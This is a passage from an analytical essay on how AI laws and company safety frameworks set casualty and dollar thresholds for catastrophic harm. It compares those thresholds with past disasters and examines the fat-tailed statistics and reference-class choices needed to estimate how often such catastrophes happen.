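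The death figure also changed late in the process. In an earlier analysis for a July hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the committee gave it as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, which could result from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. By September legislators had halved the figure and removed the language about schemes and courses of conduct. The September analysis lists more than a dozen amendments, most of which narrowed the bill, but it doesn't mention the halving among them.

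The casualty figure also drew little opposition. The business groups quoted in the analysis objected instead to the focus on large companies, the treatment of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties. Perhaps they saw little reason to contest the figure because exceeding it mainly means more paperwork.

California had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable measures to prevent "critical harms" and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. For weapons, the threshold was "mass casualties", with no number given. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, it was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, half the later dollar figure.

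Newsom vetoed it, mainly objecting that it targeted models by size and cost regardless of how people would use them. He also wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He did not object to the bill's harm figures, but judging by the committee's explanation, those in the successor he signed don't meet that standard either.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a threshold of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought its text, including the definition of catastrophic risk, close to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all current US bills use figures of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion. Because drafters borrow from one another, several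 bills with the same unexplained number aren't much better evidence for it than one. The California committee, for example, acknowledged that SB 53 drew on SB 1047.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets no such number. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic risks", which include large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities.

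The Code also calls for companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, as numbers or qualitative ratings, which is more than California asks for. But regulators let each company decide what combination of the two is acceptable. OpenAI reports that it estimates severity and probability for three of its four systemic risks, yet the tiers it uses for decisions still describe model abilities.

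### The lines beside past disasters

The table arranges the main thresholds and some past disasters roughly by size. Disasters are in italics.

| Threshold or disaster | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| xAI's threshold in 2025 | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion |
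| *NotPetya cyberattack, 2017* | No known deaths | About $10 billion |
| *September 11 attacks, 2001* | 2,977 killed | Tens of billions of dollars |
| *Bhopal gas leak, 1984* | 3,787 killed by the state government's count; other estimates exceed 15,000 | $470 million paid in settlement |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| *COVID-19*, the anchor for Anthropic's CB-2 | 7–13 million killed | $8.5–28 trillion |
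| *1918 influenza* | About 40–50 million killed | No comparable figure |

The September 11 count leaves out the 19 hijackers. The figure for NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, is a White House estimate that a former official confirmed to *Wired*. For the 1918 influenza, the lower figure is about 2% of the world's population, and the higher one is the CDC's estimate of at least 50 million deaths. The money column mixes legal settlements with damage done, so it is only useful for comparing scale.

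The death toll of COVID-19 is between 140,000 and 260,000 times California's 50-person threshold, a gap of more than five orders of magnitude. In dollars, the gap is about four orders of magnitude. The two ends of this range pose different statistical problems. Accidents that kill more than 50 people happen every year, though very few involve the weapons or autonomous systems that SB 53 covers. At the upper end, there are only a few natural pandemics.

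NotPetya caused about ten times the damage needed to pass California's dollar line, but at most a twentieth of the damage OpenAI requires for severe harm. Human attackers launched it, however, and a similar attack today might not meet the rest of California's definition. NotPetya is often described as the costliest cyberattack in history, so a researcher estimating how often cyberattacks pass OpenAI's threshold would have no clear example to count.

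The death and dollar figures within each threshold don't match each other either. California's work out to $20 million per casualty, and OpenAI's to around $100 million, taking the smallest numbers its wording allows. COVID-19 cost something like $650,000 to $4 million per death on the estimates above. An epidemic with that ratio would pass either threshold on deaths long before it passed on money, while a cyberattack like NotPetya could pass only on money. In practice each threshold contains two separate tests for different kinds of disaster, so a developer with evidence about one test has learned little about the other.

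### A limit with a frequency attached

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also has a criterion based on 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency. Its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, proposed treating the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident killing 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 per year.

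The criterion originated in studies of Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where some 30,000 people lived close to oil, gas and chemical installations. The regulator published reports on the island in 1978 and 1981. Its analysts estimated how often tanks, pipes and ships might fail, where the resulting fire or gas would go, and how many people it would kill. They had no record of past disasters at Canvey to count, so they estimated the frequency of a disaster from the frequencies of smaller failures.

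Analysts usually present such results as a frequency–fatality curve, or F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both scales are normally logarithmic. The curve falls from left to right because accidents that kill at least 1,000 people can't be more frequent than accidents that kill at least ten. For rare events, the curve is nearly the same as the exceedance probability P(L > s), drawn for every severity instead of one. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart, and if a plant's curve rises above it at any point, the risk is too high.

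The British guidance gives one point on the chart. Analysts often extend it to a line by keeping F × N constant:

F × N = (1/5,000) × 50 = 0.01

On that line, an accident killing 500 or more people may happen no more than once in 50,000 years, and one killing 5,000 or more no more than once in 500,000. At seven million deaths, the low estimate for COVID-19, the limit would be once in 700 million years. Nobody designed the rule for pandemics, and no one could check whether a developer met that figure. But a severity threshold doesn't set a tolerable frequency, and under this rule that frequency would be 140,000 times higher at California's threshold than at Anthropic's.

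To see what the frequency adds, suppose California adopted the British limit for AI-assisted attacks. Using invented numbers again, assume that there is one attempt every two years, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and one success in 50 kills 50 or more people. The yearly chance of such an attack is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02, or one in 10,000, which is within the limit. If a model tripled the chance of success, the yearly chance would rise to three in 10,000, which exceeds the limit. A severity threshold alone would not distinguish the two cases, because an attack that kills 50 people is possible in both.

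Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to limit each developer's risk or the combined risk from all developers. If ten developers could each add a risk of one in 5,000 a year, the total could reach about one in 500. The British criterion avoids some of this problem because an industrial site has a clear boundary, and the regulator can add up all the risks inside it.

A chemical plant is also an easier case because engineers have records of how often valves and tanks fail, and these failures don't involve an attacker looking for ways around the safety system. Even so, the estimates for Canvey fell considerably between the two reports, partly because operators had made improvements and partly because analysts had refined their methods. The British figures were imprecise, but they had the advantage that critics could see and dispute both the estimate and the limit.

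### How company frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and their colleagues, mostly from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. The highest score on that criterion was 10%. OpenAI and Magic received it for defining severe harm partly in numbers, and Meta for hoping to quantify risks in future.

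The companies scored higher when they only had to describe unacceptable harm. Meta scored 75% for its list of outcomes and xAI 50% for its threshold of 100 deaths. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to "severe harm" without defining the term. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had documented how it decided what level of risk to tolerate. California's lack of explanation for its numbers is therefore fairly normal for the field.

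The scores are based on a standard the companies had never agreed to. The criteria follow an earlier proposal to bring practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into AI, made by a group that included three of the same researchers. The scores also cover only what companies have published, and companies may do more in private. The scores predate Anthropic's COVID-19 anchor and the 2026 frameworks from OpenAI, Google and xAI. But checking whether a limit on probability appears next to a level of severity takes little judgment, and the rules for accepting a risk in the newer documents still mention likelihood without setting a maximum.

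Companies have a respectable reason for leaving out a probability limit. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. A company that published a limit of one in 5,000 might honestly estimate its own risk at anywhere from one in a million to one in 100. But the researchers argue that a company that sets only capability thresholds still accepts some level of risk without stating it.

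They suggest mapping likelihood against severity on graded scales, with bands such as 0–10 deaths, 11–100 deaths and so on up to millions. This seems better suited to the evidence than a single line, since a developer might have some idea of how likely an attack is to kill dozens of people but almost no idea of how likely one is to kill millions. They also want governments to help set the limits, partly because damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic for a poorer one.

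But Raman and colleagues don't give a tolerable likelihood for any of the bands. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they recommend another capability threshold, with no death toll or frequency. A model crosses it if it is "substantially more useful" to attackers than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals.

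## Statistical evidence: how far past losses predict larger ones

Few past disasters were as bad as COVID-19, so a developer has to estimate q(s), the chance that a successful attack grows past the threshold, by fitting a curve to smaller events and extending it. The curve's slope is hardest to measure at the large end, where the threshold is.

### Fat tails

Human heights have a thin tail, so nobody is even twice as tall as the average adult. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) imagined the United States if heights had roughly the same average but a fat tail. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 meters), another 10,000 would be as tall as a male giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, while 180 million would be 17 centimeters tall. Knowing only the average height would give little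 idea of how tall people could be.

Many kinds of disaster seem to follow a fat-tailed curve that statisticians call a Pareto distribution, or power law. If m is the smallest loss to which the curve applies, the chance that a loss L is larger than s is

P(L > s) = (s/m)^(−α), for s at or above m

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower α means a fatter tail. Each tenfold increase in size divides the chance of an event at least that large by 10^α, whether the increase is from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 or from one million to ten million. The relationship is therefore a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, like the British F–N curve. The British limit keeps F × N constant, so it has the same slope as a curve with α = 1.

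Suppose an event has killed more than 1,000 people. The chance that it kills more than 10 million, roughly the toll of COVID-19, is

- about 1 in 630 if α = 0.7
- 1 in 10,000 if α = 1
- 1 in a million if α = 1.5

These are values of q(s) if a successful attack is defined as one that kills more than 1,000 people. If a trial showed that a model doubled attackers' chance of success, the model's contribution to the risk would be about 1,600 times larger at α = 0.7 than at α = 1.5.

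The tail index α also determines the average size of losses above a threshold s, which is αs/(α − 1). That is 3 times the threshold at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite. With α = 1, disasters ten times larger are ten times rarer, so those that kill 10 to 100 million people add as much to the average as those that kill 1 to 10 million, and every higher tenfold band adds the same amount again. With α = 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below it. The true average is finite because no disaster can kill more people than are alive, but its value depends on where and how the curve stops.

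Growth is one reason to expect such curves. Suppose an outbreak doubles every week, and health workers have a 50% chance each week of stopping it. About one outbreak in 1,000 lasts ten weeks, and by then it is about 1,000 times larger, which means α = 1. If the weekly chance of stopping it is 40%, one outbreak in 165 lasts ten weeks, and α is about 0.74. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, makes a similar point about pandemics: their growth rates have a thin tail, but their death tolls have a fat one. A pathogen designed to be hard to contain could therefore have a lower α than natural diseases, and data on natural diseases would not show this.

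(Researchers define the exponent in different ways. Some report 1/α and others α + 1. The figures below are all converted to α.)

### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and colleagues used a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks between 1968 and June 2006, of which 9,101 had killed at least one person. The average toll was 4.35. To estimate α, they looked only at the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, because the straight line starts around there. The usual estimate is

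α ≈ n / [ln(L₁/m) + … + ln(Lₙ/m)]

where n is the number of events above the cutoff m, and its standard error is about α/√n. They got α = 1.38, give or take 0.06. At that value, about one in 24 attacks that pass any given size also pass ten times that size. They concluded that the largest attacks are statistically part of the same pattern as the small ones, however different they are for the people who plan or suffer them.

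Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how likely an attack as deadly as September 11 was. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the one on New York, which they counted as a single event with 2,749 deaths. The deadliest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people. They resampled the remaining attacks 10,000 times and fitted a power law to each resample. From these fits, they estimated that each attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being as deadly as the one they had removed, which gives a 30% chance of at least one such attack over the whole period.

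Clauset and Woodard repeated the exercise with curves that eventually fall faster than any power law. One was the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so the line on the chart bends gradually downward. It gave 11%, and another curve, the stretched exponential, gave 19%. A power law with a variable cutoff gave 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Even with data on thousands of attacks, they couldn't rule out any of these shapes for the tail, although Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal six years earlier.

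Still, the central estimates differ by only about a factor of three, which is good agreement for an event nearly six times deadlier than any other in the data. Uncertainty about the number of future attacks, λ, mattered more than uncertainty about the curve, q(s). For 2012–2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of another attack that size if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000.

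The estimates also come mostly from attacks with bombs, fires and guns. Attacks with unconventional weapons have a fatter tail than conventional ones, but chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size, so the database contains little evidence about the weapons that most worry AI developers.

According to *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), participants in the discussion published with the paper questioned whether attacks are independent of one another and come from the same distribution. Clauset and Woodard had already written that it would be "foolish" to believe this assumption in a strong sense. They thought it was reasonable for the whole world over several decades, and they found a similar probability when they used only attacks from before September 2001.

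### Epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. For the 25 deadliest epidemics, which each killed about 200,000 people or more, they estimated a tail index of about 0.62, low enough that the fitted distribution has an infinite mean.

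To get a finite mean, they capped the toll at the world's population, 7.7 billion. They then rescaled the tolls so that 7.7 billion became infinity while historical tolls barely changed. Even the Black Death's toll, 137.5 million, changed by less than 1%. They fitted the power law to the rescaled tolls and converted the result back. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, the estimated mean toll was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million for those on record. They call the higher figure a "shadow mean" because it allows for disasters that are possible but haven't happened yet.

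COVID-19 entered their table in April 2020 with 133,500 deaths, too few to be in the tail. Its toll is now at least 50 times higher. If it killed 7 to 13 million people, only five to seven of the other epidemics in the table were deadlier, and only the Black Death killed ten times as many.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fits them at least as well as a power law. The estimate of α depended heavily on the cutoff, rising from 0.34 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000 and more than 1 for the highest cutoffs. A true power law would give roughly the same value each time, whereas a log-normal would produce this kind of drift. Corral also pointed out that the standard formula for α assumes a fat tail, so getting a value from it doesn't prove that the tail is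 fat.

Corral didn't claim that the log-normal is correct, and there is a theoretical case for the fat tail, although data from 72 epidemics can't confirm it. A simple model of contagion gives a power law with α = 0.5 if each infected person infects exactly one other on average. Societies may push large epidemics toward that point by taking strong measures when a disease is spreading fast and relaxing them when cases fall.

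This dispute matters more for some questions than for others. The table gives the chance, calculated from the published fits, that an epidemic that has already killed more than 200,000 people will pass various higher tolls.

| Deaths passed | Cirillo and Taleb's power law | Corral's log-normal | Share of the 25 largest epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 19% | 18% | 20% |
| 100 million | 5% | 4% | 4% |
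| 1 billion | 1% | 0.7% | None |

The two curves agree closely up to 100 million because they were fitted to the same data. Someone who only wants the chance of passing 10 million therefore doesn't need to know which curve is right. But both could be inaccurate, since the 20% here comes from five epidemics out of 25 and has a standard error of eight percentage points.

When COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral compared estimates of its expected final toll. The 18 past epidemics that reached a million deaths killed 21 million people on average. Even the log-normal distribution, which supposedly has a thinner tail than a power law, gave a mean of 109 million, about five times the historical average. A power law with α below 1 and no cap gave an infinite mean.

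Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the cap by measuring an epidemic's intensity, or deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They listed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and had death tolls for 182 of them. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. The tail index for intensity was 0.71, which isn't directly comparable with 0.62 because a slow epidemic can kill many people at low intensity.

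Marani and colleagues' main addition was to let the number of new epidemics change over time. That number varied ninefold, so the chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27% to 1.9% a year. The average wait for one was 91 years around 1918, but 400 years at the rate of 2000–2019. If environmental change triples the rate at which new diseases emerge, as they think it might, the wait would fall to 127 years.

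The paper gives two estimates of how often a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 should recur. At the reported rate of 2.5 million deaths a year, the average is once every 59 years. But lockdowns and other measures reduced the toll, and if the virus would otherwise have killed eight times as many people, the average is once every 209 years. The paper's estimate of a 38% chance of experiencing such a pandemic in a 100-year lifetime uses the 209-year figure. With the 59-year figure, the chance would be 82%. Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify whether "COVID-19" means the pandemic that happened or the one that would have happened without countermeasures. The 59-year figure is probably too low in any case, because estimates of excess deaths are well above the reported count.

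### Cyber losses

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied how many people's personal records were lost in each data breach. They found a tail exponent α of 0.7 ± 0.1 for organizations of every type and size, even though losses had been growing rapidly until mid-2006. When α is below 1, total losses grow faster than the time over which they accumulate, because a much larger breach is more likely to occur in a longer period. By their formula, doubling the period multiplies the total by about 2.7.

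Research on financial losses from cyber incidents has produced results similar to those for lost records. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, gives tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports values below 1 across business sectors for 2008–2020, and warns that this could make the risk uninsurable.

If the same tail continued far enough, between a fifth and a quarter of cyberattacks that cost more than NotPetya's $10 billion would also cost more than $100 billion, which is close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. But the tail's slope was measured on ordinary losses and may not hold beyond the costliest attack on record.

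### Errors near the edge of the record

An error in α matters more the further one extrapolates. Cirillo and Taleb had 25 epidemics in their tail, and one standard error on either side of their estimate gives a range for α of about 0.47 to 0.91. Across that range, the chance that a loss exceeds ten times its starting size falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 8, and the chance that it exceeds 10,000 times that size falls from 1 in 74 to 1 in 4,300. Two standard errors would include values of α above 1, and Cirillo and Taleb concede that the mean could turn out to be finite with more data. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many large epidemics, and the existing ones occurred over more than 2,400 years.

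*Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024), the main revision of this work in recent years, showed that Cirillo and Taleb's cap changes the distribution much more than it appears to. An uncapped power law gives some probability to impossible tolls, above the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb's method moves nearly all of that probability to tolls just below the cap, so it assumes a surprising number of epidemics that kill almost everybody, and Corral saw no physical reason for this.

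Corral then kept α at 0.62 and tried other ways of ending the curve. The mean toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million, against 14.0 million in the record. Most of these curves are almost identical up to a billion deaths, and a set of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large, so we can't tell from the data which ending is right. With a plain cutoff at 8 billion, the mean was 18.3 million. About 80% of that comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death, though none that deadly has ever happened. Corral concluded that it is "pointless" to calculate the mean and that people should assess the risk in other ways.

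This is a strong objection to the shadow mean but a weaker one to Cirillo and Taleb's practical advice that governments should prepare for extremes rather than for an average forecast, because one can accept that advice without knowing the mean.

Old death tolls are uncertain too. Cirillo and Taleb's sources put the Black Death at 75 to 200 million deaths and the 1918 influenza at 17 to 100 million. To test how much this matters, they made 10,000 copies of their data with every toll changed at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 with up to seven epidemics missing. They still found an infinite mean. The 20% is fairly small, given that the low estimate for 1918 is 71% below the figure they used, but they report reaching the same conclusion with all the low estimates or all the high ones. An error that multiplied every toll by the same factor would not change α, because it would move the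 curve sideways without changing its slope.

Missing epidemics are a more serious problem. Between the mid-eighth century and 1485, the list contains only the Black Death. Corral easily found ten Spanish epidemics missing from the list, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Historians are more likely to have recorded the largest epidemics than medium-sized ones, which makes the tail look fatter than it was, and leaving out more epidemics at random can't correct for that. Modern records have a different gap, since about 76% of the 293,658 recorded conflict events in *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) have only one estimate of deaths.

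Events also influence one another. September 11 led to the invasion of Iraq, and the insurgency that followed explains most of the later rise in terrorism deaths, according to *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026). In Clauset and Woodard's data, deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. Treating these as thousands of independent observations would lead to overconfidence. The 2026 paper uses a Hawkes process, a model in which one event temporarily makes others more likely. Attacks that relied on the same AI model would also share a cause.

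Changes in population and medicine also affect how well past losses predict larger ones. The Antonine Plague killed about 7.5 million people in the second century, or 3.7% of the world's population. The same share in 2020 would have been 283 million. But large outbreaks have become less common, which Wheatley and Sornette (2015) credit to sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics. In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, they counted 13 outbreaks with more than 10,000 deaths from 1900 to 1960 and only one from 1960 to 2015. For 168 outbreaks since 1960 with more than 300 deaths, they found α = 1.05 ± 0.08.

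At that value, an outbreak with 1,000 deaths has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of passing 10 million. At Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, the chance would be 1 in 300. The lower, modern estimate depends on which outbreaks Wheatley and Sornette left out. Their data exclude HIV/AIDS, which by their own account has killed about 36 million people, and their count of large outbreaks seems to omit the 1968 influenza, which killed more than a million. The choice of which past events to include changes the estimate here by a factor of about 50.

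### Dragon kings

All of these methods assume that the largest events come from the same process as the smaller ones. *Prediction* (2010) explains that, on this view, a great earthquake is a small one that didn't stop growing. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argued that some of the largest events have separate causes and are bigger than the curve would predict. He called them dragon kings and claimed to have found them in six systems, including financial markets, earthquakes and epileptic seizures. If that is right, extending the curve underestimates the worst disasters, but their separate causes may give warning signs.

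Wheatley and Sornette studied 184 events at nuclear plants, from minor incidents to major accidents. Fukushima, with an expected cost of $170 billion, accounted for 60% of the total damage. The costs of the three costliest accidents were higher than predicted by a curve that already had a very fat tail (α = 0.61). Wheatley and Sornette suggest that once a release of radiation passes a certain size, it becomes a runaway disaster.

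Wheatley and Sornette also consider the 1918 influenza a dragon king. Crowded army camps and troopships spread the virus, while wartime governments censored the news and did little to stop the spread. These are plausible reasons for an exceptional death toll, but the statistical test is weak. It compared outbreaks from before 1960 with a curve for outbreaks since 1960, so it may have detected only improvements in medicine. Wheatley and Sornette also classed a 1947 cholera outbreak in Egypt, which killed 10,276 people, as an outlier. This seems inconsistent with their curve, on which about four of the 168 outbreaks since 1960 should have killed more than 10,000.

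Clauset and Woodard's work on September 11 is the clearest counterexample. They estimated that an ordinary fat-tailed distribution gave an attack of that size an 11–35% chance of happening, even though it was nearly six times deadlier than the next one. A large gap at the top of the record should be expected from a fat tail, so it isn't enough to show that the largest event was a dragon king with a separate cause.

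Other replies concern prediction. *Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) accepts that some events don't fit a power law but says their predictability is controversial. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, were encouraged by the evidence, yet described the field as "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. Wheatley and Sornette found that the tests for such events are highly sensitive to the curve assumed for ordinary ones. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) defends the idea and cites advance warnings of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of falls in the Chinese stock market. But researchers can watch a bubble grow because markets constantly produce new prices, and they have no similar stream of data on secret weapons programs.

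The dispute matters for AI because a disaster involving a weapon designed with a model's help would have a cause absent from every earlier event in the record. Such a disaster could be a dragon king even if September 11 and the 1918 influenza were not. In that case, Sornette's theory gives a reason to distrust the extended curve, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate a better one.

### The largest event is not a ceiling

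A future disaster can be worse than any on record, though people sometimes treat the worst so far as a limit. If the next major epidemic comes from the same process as the 72 on Cirillo and Taleb's list, each of the 73 is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a 1 in 73 chance of setting a record. The chance that at least one of the next 72 epidemics does so is 50%. These probabilities are the same whether the distribution of epidemic sizes has a thin tail or a fat one.

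The tail index affects how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. With α = 1.5, half of all record-breaking events would be more than 1.6 times as large as the old record. With α = 0.62, half would be more than three times as large, which for epidemics means over 400 million deaths. The mean excess is even less certain, because it depends on the part of the curve where there are no data. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimated that one should occur at least every 12,000 years on average. Such a pandemic would be around 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in their data, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the same power law holds beyond the data.

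A handful of natural epidemics have been deadlier than COVID-19, so the historical record includes events that meet a threshold such as "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19. Marani and colleagues' two figures suggest that researchers can estimate how often such epidemics occur to within a factor of perhaps three or four. Anthropic's earlier wording, "far beyond" COVID-19, was near the limit of the record, since only the Black Death was ten times as deadly. No recorded biological attack has come close to either threshold.

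Fat tails also raise the expected damage. The earlier figure of $85–280 billion a year assumed a disaster exactly as costly as COVID-19, but Anthropic's threshold includes anything worse. If losses above that threshold had a tail index of 1.5, the expected damage would be three times as high, and at 1.1, eleven times as high. At 0.7, it would depend on the cap on losses, which nobody can estimate from past disasters.

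## Comparative evidence: choosing which past events count

Anyone who fits a curve to past losses must first decide which losses belong together. Cirillo and Taleb chose a different set of epidemics from Wheatley and Sornette, and the two choices led to estimates that differ by a factor of about 50. There are even more options for an epidemic that people cause, because it could be grouped with other disease outbreaks or with crimes, laboratory accidents or acts of war, which have very different histories.

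### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past events that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one being forecast. The base rate is how often the event happened within that class. Suppose a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons wants to know his chance of living to 80. Men of 60, smokers and runners have different survival rates, and he belongs to all three groups. He can't tell from those rates which group to use.

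Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects all the main theories of probability, not only frequentism, which defines probability as a frequency, as many philosophers had thought. For example, subjectivists define probability as a degree of belief. On their view a person can hold any consistent opinion, but someone who wants frequencies to guide that opinion still has to choose which frequencies to use. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The man's chance given that he smokes and his chance given that he runs are then both correct, and they don't conflict because they are conditional on different facts. Hájek conceded that this leaves open which of them the man should act on.

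The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class of events that has reliable statistics. For the CB-2 threshold, the narrowest class would be attacks in which a well-resourced team used AI to design a new pathogen, but no such attack is known. A forecaster therefore has to include events that are less similar, and people can reasonably disagree about which differences to accept.

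Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go wrong, is a prominent defender of using reference classes anyway. Planners usually take an inside view, forecasting from the details of their own plan. Flyvbjerg wants them to start with the outside view, which means looking at how similar finished projects turned out. *Regression to the tail*, a study of the Olympics that he co-wrote, found that every Games since 1960 had gone over budget, by an average of 172% after inflation, so a host city that expects to stay within its budget should explain why its Games would be different.

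Looking only at the average of even a good reference class can be misleading. Flyvbjerg (2020), in *The law of regression to the tail*, argued that disasters with fat tails don't regress to the mean, the pattern Francis Galton described in which very tall parents tend to have children closer to average height. After an extreme disaster, people should expect a more extreme one sooner or later, and Flyvbjerg thinks a pandemic worse than COVID-19 is only a matter of time. He therefore advises taking the outside view but preparing for the tail.

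This works well for the Olympics because the plausible reference classes all lead to the same conclusion. A city should expect to overspend whether it compares itself with past Games, stadiums or large public projects in general. Flyvbjerg's argument is much less useful when the classes lead to different conclusions.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that people who make many predictions at once, such as insurers, can use statistical tools to reduce the problem. If two of an insurer's models disagree about thousands of customers, the insurer can tell which model was worse from the claims those customers later make. But the paper accepts that these tools can't settle the probability of a single case, and a pandemic caused by an AI-assisted attack is a single case.

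### A worked example with four classes

Four classes of past events are relevant to estimating how likely people are to cause an epidemic on COVID-19's scale in a given year: natural pandemics, laboratory escapes, biological attacks by non-state groups, and state weapons programs.

This section takes COVID-19's scale to be about 10 million deaths, which is within the range of 7 to 13 million that Anthropic quotes from *The Economist* but is probably too low. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) uses a later estimate from the same magazine of about 27 million excess deaths by November 2023. With 27 million as the threshold, one of the four natural pandemics counted below would no longer qualify, but the other counts would stay the same.

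**Natural pandemics.** Researchers have good estimates of influenza deaths only for about the last 140 years, so this count starts in 1889. From then to the end of 2025, four pandemics reached this scale: the plague that spread worldwide from 1894 (more than 10 million deaths, most of them in India), the 1918 influenza (50–100 million), HIV/AIDS (33 million by 2022) and COVID-19. The influenza pandemics of 1889, 1957, 1968 and 2009 each killed 4 million people or fewer, according to Our World in Data. Four events in 137 years is a rate of 2.9% a year, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 7.5%. Marani and colleagues' fitted curve gives 0.5–1.7% a year, depending on whether it is adjusted for lockdowns.

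The rate also depends on the period. *Post-COVID-19* (2024) counted pandemics that killed at least a million people a year. They occurred once every 348 years on average before 1855 and once every 33 years since. Some of the increase is probably real, because more people live closer together and travel further. But earlier populations were smaller, so pandemics were less likely to reach that threshold, and early records are poor, so some that did may be missing.

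Natural pandemics are mainly useful for estimating how large an epidemic becomes once it has started, whatever its cause. They don't measure how often people cause epidemics.

Nobody has confirmed that a laboratory escape caused an epidemic on COVID-19's scale, but the absence of confirmed cases still gives an upper bound on how often this happens. If an event happens at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is exp(−rn), which falls below 5% when r is more than about 3/n. No case has been confirmed in the 80 years since 1946, around the start of modern virus research, so the rate is probably below 3.7% a year. This bound is weak because it is higher than the rate of natural pandemics.

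The best candidate for a smaller event is the 1977 influenza, which killed about 700,000 people according to the World Economic Forum's *The Spanish flu and the global impact of the largest influenza pandemic* (2020). The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses normally change considerably in 27 years, so many researchers suspect that this one had been kept frozen. According to ScienceAlert, fears of a swine flu pandemic in 1976 had led to a worldwide surge in research on related viruses, and laboratories in several countries could have released one by accident. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that researchers now attributed the outbreak to vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits in the Far East. If he was right, people caused the epidemic, but they did so by deliberately exposing recruits to a live virus, which is not strictly a laboratory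 escape.

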